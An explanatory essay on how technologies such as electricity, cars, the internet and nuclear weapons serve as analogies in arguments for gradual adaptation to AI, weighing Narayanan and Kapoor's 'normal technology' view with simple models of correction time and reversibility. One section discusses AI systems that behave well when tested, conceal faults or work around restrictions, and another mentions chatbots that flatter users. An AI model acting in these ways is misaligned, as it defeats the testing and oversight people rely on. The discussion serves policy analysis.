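# Historical technology analogies used to argue for gradual adaptation to AI

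## Who compares AI with earlier technologies, and what they conclude

In debates about how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence (AI), computer scientists, investors and heads of technology companies often compare it with electricity, the car or the internet. They describe what happened when the earlier technology arrived and draw a conclusion about AI. Many conclude that society can adjust its laws, firms and habits step by step as problems appear, without drastic measures such as halting development. People who hold this view are incrementalists. A precedent is an earlier technology, or an earlier fear about one, that they cite as a guide to AI.

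In its simplest form the incrementalist argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier technologies of great consequence took decades to change society, and people repaired the harms as they appeared.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made repair possible.
3. So people can repair the harms of AI too, mostly with the institutions they already have.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which holds only if AI spreads slowly, people can undo their mistakes with it, and AI systems do not cause serious harm by acting on their own.

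### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, is the main statement of the argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal". Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions.

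Their case for gradual change starts by distinguishing four things that "AI progress" can mean. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process in which use spreads and organisations adapt to the technology. If the technology is disruptive, diffusion can also require new laws and norms.

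Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, gives an example and a measure for each stage. A language model is an invention, and benchmarks (standard tests) measure it. A code editor that runs on the model is an innovation, measured by "uplift" studies, which check whether people do better work with the tool than without it. Surveys measure early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps. Only economic indicators measure the last stage, when organisations have adapted. A jump in benchmark scores is therefore evidence of progress in invention, but it doesn't show what will happen at the other three stages.

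Different obstacles also slow each stage. Researchers herd around popular ideas. Products are delayed when models can't do reliably what they can do some of the time. Users have to learn new habits, and firms have to reorganise. To show how much reliability matters, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop of trying, gathering data and trying again. AlphaZero took a few hours, while the cars took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could scale up each round of driving.

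The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model was given part of the answer. Such errors are hard to catch in complex models, and the authors think institutions keep using older methods because they fear them. The authors had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, including criminal risk scores, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

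With electricity, computers and the internet, developers built applications, users rearranged their work around them, and developers learned from the result. That loop ran for several decades in each case, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, even if progress in methods speeds up arbitrarily. They think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it. This lets them accept nearly any forecast about capabilities and still predict gradual change. Anyone who thinks an AI system could do serious damage from inside a laboratory, before any outside organisation has chosen to rely on it, will disagree with them about where the risks arise.

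They also do not try to prove that AI is similar enough to electricity for the old pattern to hold. They openly assume it, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". That is a reasonable way to use history, but it makes the precedents a default that evidence about AI itself can overturn.

### Resilience instead of restriction

If AI's effects arrive slowly and through deployment, governments have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. They take the idea from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution require identifying the dangers beforehand, which all four writers think is impractical for AI. Liability applies after a harm has occurred, but courts may struggle to establish what caused it, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage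 development. Resilience means acting in advance to limit the damage from any harm that does occur.

In practice this covers many measures. Some would help whatever AI turns out to be: early warning systems, compulsory reports of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, and a healthy free press. Others, such as open releases of powerful models and a variety of regulators instead of one, would help only if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the second group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these measures, and ask policymakers to be ready to change course.

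They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They argue that such limits are unenforceable, since the know-how is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that the limits are dangerous, because if everyone depends on models from a few companies, one flaw reaches every user, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their position reflects their view that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, a judgement they returned to in 2026. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts against the intent of its developer or user with disastrous results.

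Narayanan and Kapoor still support regulation, and several of the precedents in their essay are cases where it worked. Companies in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including automatic halts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we can and must regulate" AI when it enters a new area of high consequence. Their analysis excludes military AI, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to apply their conclusion to all uses of AI.

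### What "normal" means

The word "normal" caused trouble, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would in an ideal world have been the better title. They had chosen "normal" to distinguish their view from the idea that AI is an exception to the usual rules.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", but they do not mean that it is mundane or predictable. Cars and social media changed society in ways nobody could have predicted from the engineering alone, because the changes came from the interaction between the technology and its users. Chatbots have already had similarly surprising effects. Few observers foresaw how many people would take up AI companions, or the episodes of "AI psychosis" linked to chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. Many did predict that AI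 would manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say had not happened. They also cite a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has acknowledged that his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.

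Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is a harder problem for policymakers than a predictable technology would be, because institutions will have to react quickly to things they did not expect. If social effects can't be predicted, Narayanan and Kapoor's own precedents may indicate what kind of process to expect, and perhaps how long it takes, but not which harms will occur.

A person can accept that AI is a "normal" technology and still expect a difficult few decades, because normal technologies can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor count the Industrial Revolution as a precedent even though it brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation. The risks they take most seriously include inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and large job losses in particular occupations. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson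 (2026) lists earlier disruptions that were normal in this sense. Railways, Standard Oil and AT&T produced bubbles, winner-take-all markets or monopolies that governments had to deal with. The internal combustion engine displaced farm workers before it brought long-run growth. Meatpacking and coal mining went through years of chaos over safety.

The guide also restates its core position that a long causal chain runs from a gain in AI capability to an effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The guide calls this a very weak claim and says many readers find it almost tautological.

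The argument may be less modest than it seems. It is hard to deny that AI's effects come through deployment. But the policy conclusion depends on a much stronger claim, that this process takes decades and leaves time to react at each point. Somebody could accept the whole causal chain and still think AI will move through it in three years. The precedents matter because they are the main evidence for the stronger claim.

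Thompson, who calls the essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI, thought in May 2026 that it fitted much of the evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. He also gave the counterargument from people who expect superintelligence: unlike cars, which changed the world but never redesigned themselves, an AI that writes code might build a better AI, which might then build an even better one.

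The paper limits its claims to a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and says that what comes after is unknown. It suggests that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about industrial society but could not have foreseen computers.

### Predicting, reassuring and recommending

Others cite the same history to predict what AI will do, to reassure an audience that the dangers are manageable, or to recommend a policy. These uses are worth separating because a precedent can be good evidence for a forecast but a poor guide to legislation.

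Narayanan and Kapoor use earlier technologies first to predict AI's effects, and their other conclusions depend on that prediction. They compare AI with factory electrification, which brought economic benefits only after owners had redesigned their buildings and methods of work, and conclude that AI's economic effects will also come only after reorganisation. In his slides, Narayanan adds a comparison with the internet. Most knowledge work now passes through it, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning. By his account, this took a few decades and had only a small effect on productivity, and some professions collapsed while the vast majority of jobs gained a tool. He predicts that generative AI will come to mediate most knowledge work in a similar way.

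In his July 2023 post *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that major innovations had brought new threats before and that people had controlled them. His main example in the passage GeekWire quoted was the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws rather than banning cars. He closed by calling this record the best reason to believe that people can manage AI's risks (Slashdot, *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'*, 2023).

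The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also reassured readers in 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He places alarm about AI in a line of moral panics (waves of public alarm out of proportion to the evidence of harm) over electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and concludes that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can. Gates, by contrast, uses a precedent in which the danger was real and regulation reduced it, so his comparison with cars supports an equivalent of the driving licence for AI.

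In a 2013 law-review article, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, argued from past scares about media and the internet that governments should prefer education, resilience and adaptation to restrictions imposed in advance. He called such scares "technopanics", meaning intense alarm over new media and technologies, especially when young people use them. He was writing about information technology in general, and incrementalists have since applied his reasoning to AI.

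Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommends adoption. On 2 September 2026 he told ministers of the G20 group of large economies in North Carolina that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea for a country as refusing electricity a century ago, according to a CNBC report carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'* (2026). He also warned that some things would "go very wrong with cybersecurity" unless people acted urgently, and told the ministers that worry was warranted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. At the same meeting Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, likened AI to roads, electricity and the internet and concluded that every country should build its own data centres, whereas Altman thought that many could rent the capacity abroad.

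Altman and Huang both sell what they were recommending, which is a reason to be cautious about their advice but doesn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the history of electricity that change will be slow. Altman concludes that no country should refuse AI, and Huang that every country should build infrastructure for it. These conclusions are compatible, but each relies on a different feature of electrification, and none follows simply from the claim that AI is like electricity.

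Gates has since changed his mind. He wrote in an August 2026 memo that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading" (*High tech leader demands restraints on AI*), because nobody has experience of a technology that people can adopt quickly or that can think and move like a human. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he reasons that earlier transitions took generations and eventually created new work for human minds, whereas AI can do the thinking itself. He now sees a very high chance of a net negative outcome on the current course, and says he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he does not expect one. Although he denies that history shows the transition will go well, he still looks to it for institutions to copy, and proposes an international body that would borrow from nuclear inspections and aviation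 regulation.

Gates had made the reassuring version of the argument about as plainly as anyone. His reasons for dropping it are claims about AI's speed and abilities that evidence can test. His reversal does not in itself refute the argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor never based theirs on his authority.

Arguments for gradual adaptation to AI rely mostly on four precedents. Electrification is the standard example of a powerful technology that took decades to change the economy. For a technology that flourished under light regulation, the standard example is the internet, which American officials decided in the 1990s to regulate lightly. Writers also cite past fears that machines would end work to caution against forecasts of mass unemployment, and past fears about new media, from novels and comics to television, to caution against public alarm in general.

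## What a precedent must show for the argument to work

That people repaired the harms of cars is a fact about cars. It is evidence about AI only if whatever made those repairs possible holds for AI as well. With that step put in, the incrementalist argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People repaired the serious harms of earlier technologies as they appeared, without drastic measures.
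2. They managed this because use spread slowly compared with the time a remedy took, because they could undo most of their mistakes, and because the technologies did not cause serious harm by acting on their own.
3. All of this is true of AI too.
4. No other difference between AI and the earlier technologies would prevent repair.
5. So people can probably repair the harms of AI as they appear.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and it is easy to accept on too little evidence. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds no true singularity in history, since disruptive changes eventually became governable through new institutions. His list includes the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases that followed 1492. Both killed a large share of the people they reached. Societies absorbed these disasters, but incrementalists need precedents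 in which the damage was repaired, which is a much higher standard. The historical record is also subject to a selection effect, because no historian could have recorded a technology that left nobody alive.

Nobody can prove premise 4, because it covers every possible difference between the precedent and AI. The fair course is to assume it is true until a critic names a difference and explains how it would hinder repair.

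### Why counting similarities is not enough

Counting the features that AI and electricity share is a poor way to judge a comparison between them. The philosopher Paul Bartha explains why such counting fails in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between one thing (the source) and another (the target), and concludes that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. Both good and bad arguments fit this form. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities were real, but Reid had no account of how moons or rotation would produce life.

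In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished an analogy's horizontal relations, which are the similarities between source and target, from its vertical relations, which connect features within each. She required the vertical relations to be causal, so a shared feature supports a prediction only if it is causally tied to the feature being predicted. She also ruled out analogies whose target is known to lack an essential causal feature of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

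AI and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, but that similarity (a horizontal relation) is not enough reason to think that people will have time to fix what goes wrong with AI. The argument also needs a causal link within the history of electricity (a vertical relation) that explains why change was gradual. For example, factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them, and rebuilding was slow. We can then ask whether AI needs anything similar.

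A shared feature can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Bartha discusses the argument that microbes might live on Mars because they live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Both places are cold, but cold hinders life. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which would have made it less like Antarctica but a better candidate for life. Breadth of use, which AI shares with electricity, may likewise count against the argument for gradual adaptation, because it makes a faulty system harder to withdraw.

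Bartha thinks Hesse's causal condition is on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. Bartha therefore asks for a clear connection of some kind in the source between the shared features and the predicted one. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

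Franklin listed the similarities between lightning and electricity and concluded only that somebody should do an experiment to test whether they were the same. Many analogies are likewise meant to show only that an idea is worth testing. Incrementalists who cite history against precautions need to show more, because they are asking governments to act as if efforts to repair the harm AI does will probably succeed.

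People can repair the harm from a technology only if the remedy arrives before the harm has grown too large, they can still go back, and the technology does not work against the repair. The conditions about speed, reversibility and agentic failure come from these requirements. These conditions depend on one another, since people can tolerate fast adoption if they can undo everything, and some permanent damage if it spreads slowly.

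### Speed and correction time

Correction time is the time from the first harm to an effective remedy, including the time people need to notice the harm. If correction time is T years and use of a technology doubles every d years, exposure to the fault grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the remedy arrives.

If a fault takes ten years to correct and use of the technology doubles every ten years, exposure to the fault doubles by the time the remedy arrives. If use doubles every year instead, exposure grows to 1,024 times its starting level, even though the fault is the same and regulators act just as quickly.

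Constant doubling is only an illustration, because real adoption levels off. Suppose instead that 1 percent of people use the technology when the first harm occurs, and that use then follows a logistic curve, the S-shape common in adoption. If use initially doubles every ten years, about 2 percent of people are users when the remedy arrives a decade later. If it initially doubles every year, about 91 percent are. That is less than 1,024-fold growth, but the remedy still arrives after nearly everyone has taken up the faulty technology. Counting users also leaves out how much each person uses the technology, which can keep rising after the number of users levels off.

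Only the ratio of T to d matters in the formula. A technology whose use doubles every year is no worse than one whose use doubles every decade if people can correct the first in one year and the second in ten. This is a good argument for measures that shorten T, such as early warning systems and compulsory incident reports. When use doubles every year, halving the correction time from ten years to five cuts the growth in exposure from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. An incrementalist also has to show that past technologies were corrected quickly enough, not just that they spread slowly, since a slow technology with a very slow remedy can do as much damage as a fast one.

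How long it takes to correct a harm depends a great deal on how easily people can trace it to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where accidents are fairly easy to attribute to product failures, with social media, where attribution is extremely hard and researchers still dispute the evidence. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They also accept that safety regulation would be harder if adoption were too rapid for regulators to intervene in time. As of April 2025, they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate as a key figure to track.

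### Reversibility and the value of waiting

Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a deployment and its harms once they recognise the harms. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time is linear, any loss is in a sense irreversible. For a decision about technology, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether people who discover that a system is harmful can stop using it without unbearable losses.

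Suppose a society can adopt a technology now or wait one period. If the technology is safe, it brings a benefit of 10 in each period of use. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 60 in each period. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, even if the society waited.

Waiting is worth 9, because there is a 90 percent chance that the technology is safe and people gain 10 by adopting it for the second period. Adopting now gives a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 in each period, which is worth 18 before subtracting the expected loss. If people can withdraw after the first period, the expected loss is 6 and adopting now is worth 12. If they can't, they suffer the loss twice, so the expected loss is 12 and adopting now is worth 6.

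Let b be the benefit per period, p the chance of harm and L the loss per period. Adopting now beats waiting if (1 − p)b > pL when withdrawal is possible, or if (1 − p)b > 2pL when it is not. In the example, (1 − p)b is 9, pL is 6 and 2pL is 12, so adopting now beats waiting only if withdrawal is possible.

Irreversible adoption still has a positive expected value here, so it would pass a simple comparison of costs and benefits. It is a mistake only because waiting is better. Reversibility changes the answer only when the loss is between 45 and 90. Below that range, adopting now is better even if it is permanent, and above it, waiting is better even if withdrawal is easy. Within the range, adoption doesn't have to be fully reversible. With a loss of 60, for example, adopting now is better as long as the chance of getting stuck is below one half.

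The reasoning is an old one in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when development is permanent, nobody yet knows what preserving the land is worth, and people may learn more later. They showed that preservation then has an extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, and that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

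Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, the sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some of them cannot switch back. The paper's example of being unable to switch back is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

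Let μ be the probability that people in the model assign to a disaster coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if so. Until a disaster happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman wanted to include lesser harms. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. With these values, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

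The best course is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors could not switch back and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. So the faster a dangerous technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when the long-run benefits are very large, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

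Gradual adoption is the best policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but they recommend a slow pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor predict one. In the model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, so governments have to hold them back by taxing use or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. If organisations are as slow to adopt as the precedents suggest, some of this delay will happen without government action. Otherwise, gradual adaptation requires restrictions in advance, which incrementalists usually hope to avoid.

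Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their results with caution. One especially relevant assumption in their model is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but concede that early adoption may help society learn.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms mainly from real use. He reaches the opposite conclusion, that this is generally a reason to speed up adoption, so that harms surface sooner and people can react. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that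 are hard to assess without real deployment.

This reply is strong in the two-period example. If people can learn the truth only through use, a society that waits faces the same gamble one period later, so waiting is worth only 3. Adopting now is then better, even if adoption is permanent.

| Can people withdraw? | How does the truth emerge? | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
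| Yes | With time | 12 | 9 |
| No | With time | 6 | 9 |
| Yes | Only through use | 12 | 3 |
| No | Only through use | 6 | 3 |

The society could do better than either choice by trying the technology in a tenth of the economy, if that is enough to reveal the truth. Even if that tenth can never withdraw, the plan is worth 8.7, which is nearly as much as waiting is worth when time alone reveals the truth, and much more than the 6 from permanent adoption everywhere. This is probably the best argument for incrementalism, since it explains why people should proceed step by step instead of rushing or standing still. It works only if harms show up while use is still small, and if somebody can keep use small until they do.

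### When the system works against the repair

An agentic failure is harm that arises because a system chooses its own actions towards a goal, against what its developers or users intended. A faulty dynamo can kill people, but it doesn't conceal the fault from an inspector or find a way round a new fuse. Engineers can take it apart, and they can expect it to behave the same way from day to day.

People can correct a technology's harms faster when the technology is passive, meaning that it doesn't behave differently during tests or work around restrictions. They have to notice the harm, trace it to a cause, design a remedy and put it in place. A system that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards delays the first step, and one that works around a restriction can force engineers to design another remedy. Suppose that each attempt takes a year and use doubles every year. Exposure to the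 harm will have doubled by the time the first fix takes effect, but if three fixes fail and the fourth works, it will have grown to 16 times its original level.

Hidden faults also undermine the learning that gradual adoption depends on. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without visible harm is evidence of safety because a harmful technology might well have revealed itself by then. But if a dangerous system looks exactly like a safe one until it does serious damage, such a year is equally likely with either, and the estimate stays at 20 percent however long people watch. Small trials fail to distinguish the two for the same reason.

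Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations do not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks. They regard deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system, use AI to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the system if detection fails.

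This argument is convincing for a machine that follows instructions too literally, because it would fail early and visibly. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well because it is being tested, since success in minor tasks is then weak evidence of how it will behave in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. The dispute is over whether detection will keep ahead of deception, and the history of electricity provides no evidence on that.

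In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) accept that institutions normally learn by analogy, often successfully, but warn of an "analogy trap" with AI. They argue that earlier technologies mainly amplified the power of existing actors, as the printing press amplified speech, whereas some AI systems exercise power themselves. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out financial trades with little human involvement. These systems do differ from a printing press, but a bank that lets software decide on loans has usually chosen to do so. Delegation can make mistakes harder to notice, but an agentic failure requires the system to act against what its developers or users intended.

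### Causes instead of resemblance

Incrementalists can object that this test addresses a cruder argument than theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction of slow change on the feedback loop between developers and users, and they give reasons why this loop should be slow for AI too, whether or not AI resembles the dynamo. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers have to learn it sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy limits the data they can learn from. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict.

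This is a good reply because it supplies the vertical relation that Hesse asked for, which a list of similarities does not. But electrification then becomes evidence only that the mechanism exists and took decades in one case, and the mechanism could still be weaker for AI. Factory owners who switched to electric power had to rearrange their buildings, whereas people who can give an AI system instructions in ordinary language may have much less to change. To conclude that adaptation to AI will take decades, Narayanan and Kapoor still need their assumption that AI is similar enough to past technologies.

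The feedback loop also explains only speed, and it may make adoption harder to reverse. If a technology becomes useful only after firms have spent years reorganising around it, those firms will find it hard to give up. The sectors that Acemoglu and Lensman describe as unable to switch back could easily be ones that adapted well. The other two conditions therefore need separate arguments, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer some, mostly about human oversight and defences outside the AI system.

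### Which past cases count

A reference class is the set of past cases from which people estimate the likelihood of a new outcome. Car insurers have an excellent one in their records of earlier accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, and no precise model like the one a poker player uses to calculate odds. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat electricity, computers and the internet as a reference class for the diffusion of AI. A critic may well ask why they accept historical evidence when it is reassuring but reject it when it might be alarming.

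The two positions are partly compatible, because a reference class can suit one question but not another. General-purpose technologies have spread through economies several times, and historians know roughly how long it took. But no machine has yet escaped human control and caused a global catastrophe, so past cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also need less from their reference class than a forecaster of catastrophe would, because they describe what they regard as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

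Still, three technologies make a very small class, and they are not separate cases, since the internet runs on computers and computers run on electricity. AI also belongs to other classes, such as software, and some software has reached huge numbers of people within a few years. "General-purpose technologies" is the right class only if the feedback loop applies to AI as it did to electricity, so the choice of class depends on the causal account and cannot be independent evidence for it.

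The argument has a more serious problem when its conclusion moves from speed to safety. If past technologies can't show that the risk of catastrophe is high, they can't show that it is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Strictly read, this doesn't claim that the risk from AI is small. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

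Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently use historical precedents to set a default expectation about how fast AI will spread while leaving the chance of catastrophe open. Policymakers should then prefer measures that help whether that chance is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such measures, and their objections to restricting access to models rest mostly on enforcement and the concentration of power. But they can't consistently treat the record of electricity as a reason to think that catastrophe is unlikely. Andreessen's argument from past panics is more open to this objection, because it uses earlier false alarms as a reference class for the danger itself.

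### The nuclear analogy

People who favour stronger controls on AI cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, which has to pass the same tests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their usual justification is that both technologies are transformative, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. As with the electricity analogy, these similarities do not show that the same policy would work.

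Several proposals would control advanced chips the way governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls can limit who builds a bomb because a bomb requires scarce physical material that inspectors can look for. Part of this reasoning applies to advanced chips, which are also physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training. The analogy is therefore stronger for limiting who can train the largest models than for controlling models already in circulation.

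Hatz argues that critics who dwell on such differences overlook other uses of the comparison. Nuclear history offers a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also contains warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A negotiator can learn from that failure without believing that AI is much like a bomb. Incrementalists can likewise use electricity as a source of questions about AI, but if both sides use their precedents this way, neither can present them as forecasts.

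Narayanan and Kapoor reply that for accidents with civilian AI the right comparison is nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the harm from poor safety fell mainly on the country that ran the station. By the same reasoning, they expect that countries won't race to adopt AI carelessly. This argument is causal, and it depends on the harm staying local. That is plausible for a badly tested hospital system, but much less so for a fault in a model that firms in many countries use, or for an agent that can act on computers abroad.

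Makrehchi uses the nuclear comparison for irreversible harm and the Industrial Revolution for economic change. This is sensible, because a precedent can be informative about one condition and useless for another. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can threaten irreversible damage, but they are poor evidence about speed because AI has far lower barriers to entry. A bomb also has no goals and cannot work around its safeguards, so nuclear history doesn't support fears of agentic failure, just as the history of electricity doesn't help incrementalists argue against them.

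## Electrification

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in New York in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. American manufacturers did not get half of their mechanical power from electricity until shortly before 1920, and their productivity rose sharply only in the decade after that. Incrementalists cite electricity because of this delay of almost forty years.

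Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the delay between electrification and its productivity gains famous in a short article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists could not explain why the many computers that companies had bought had so little effect on measured productivity. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. David argued that the large gains came only after owners rebuilt their factories around the new source of power.

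### From one shaft to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the rebuilding of factories from the reports of engineers and factory owners who took part. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. By estimates made at the time, turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke down, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

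Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use cheap power from a dam upriver, but its workers did their jobs as before.

In the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. Group drive, as this was called, let them switch off idle departments and put up buildings of a different shape. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, where belts and shafts would have been very troublesome to install. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving had little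 effect on total costs.

Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. But owners could now arrange machines in the order that work passed through them, run cranes where the shafts had been, and move one machine without stopping the rest. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who spoke at engineering meetings, so they probably over-represent successes.

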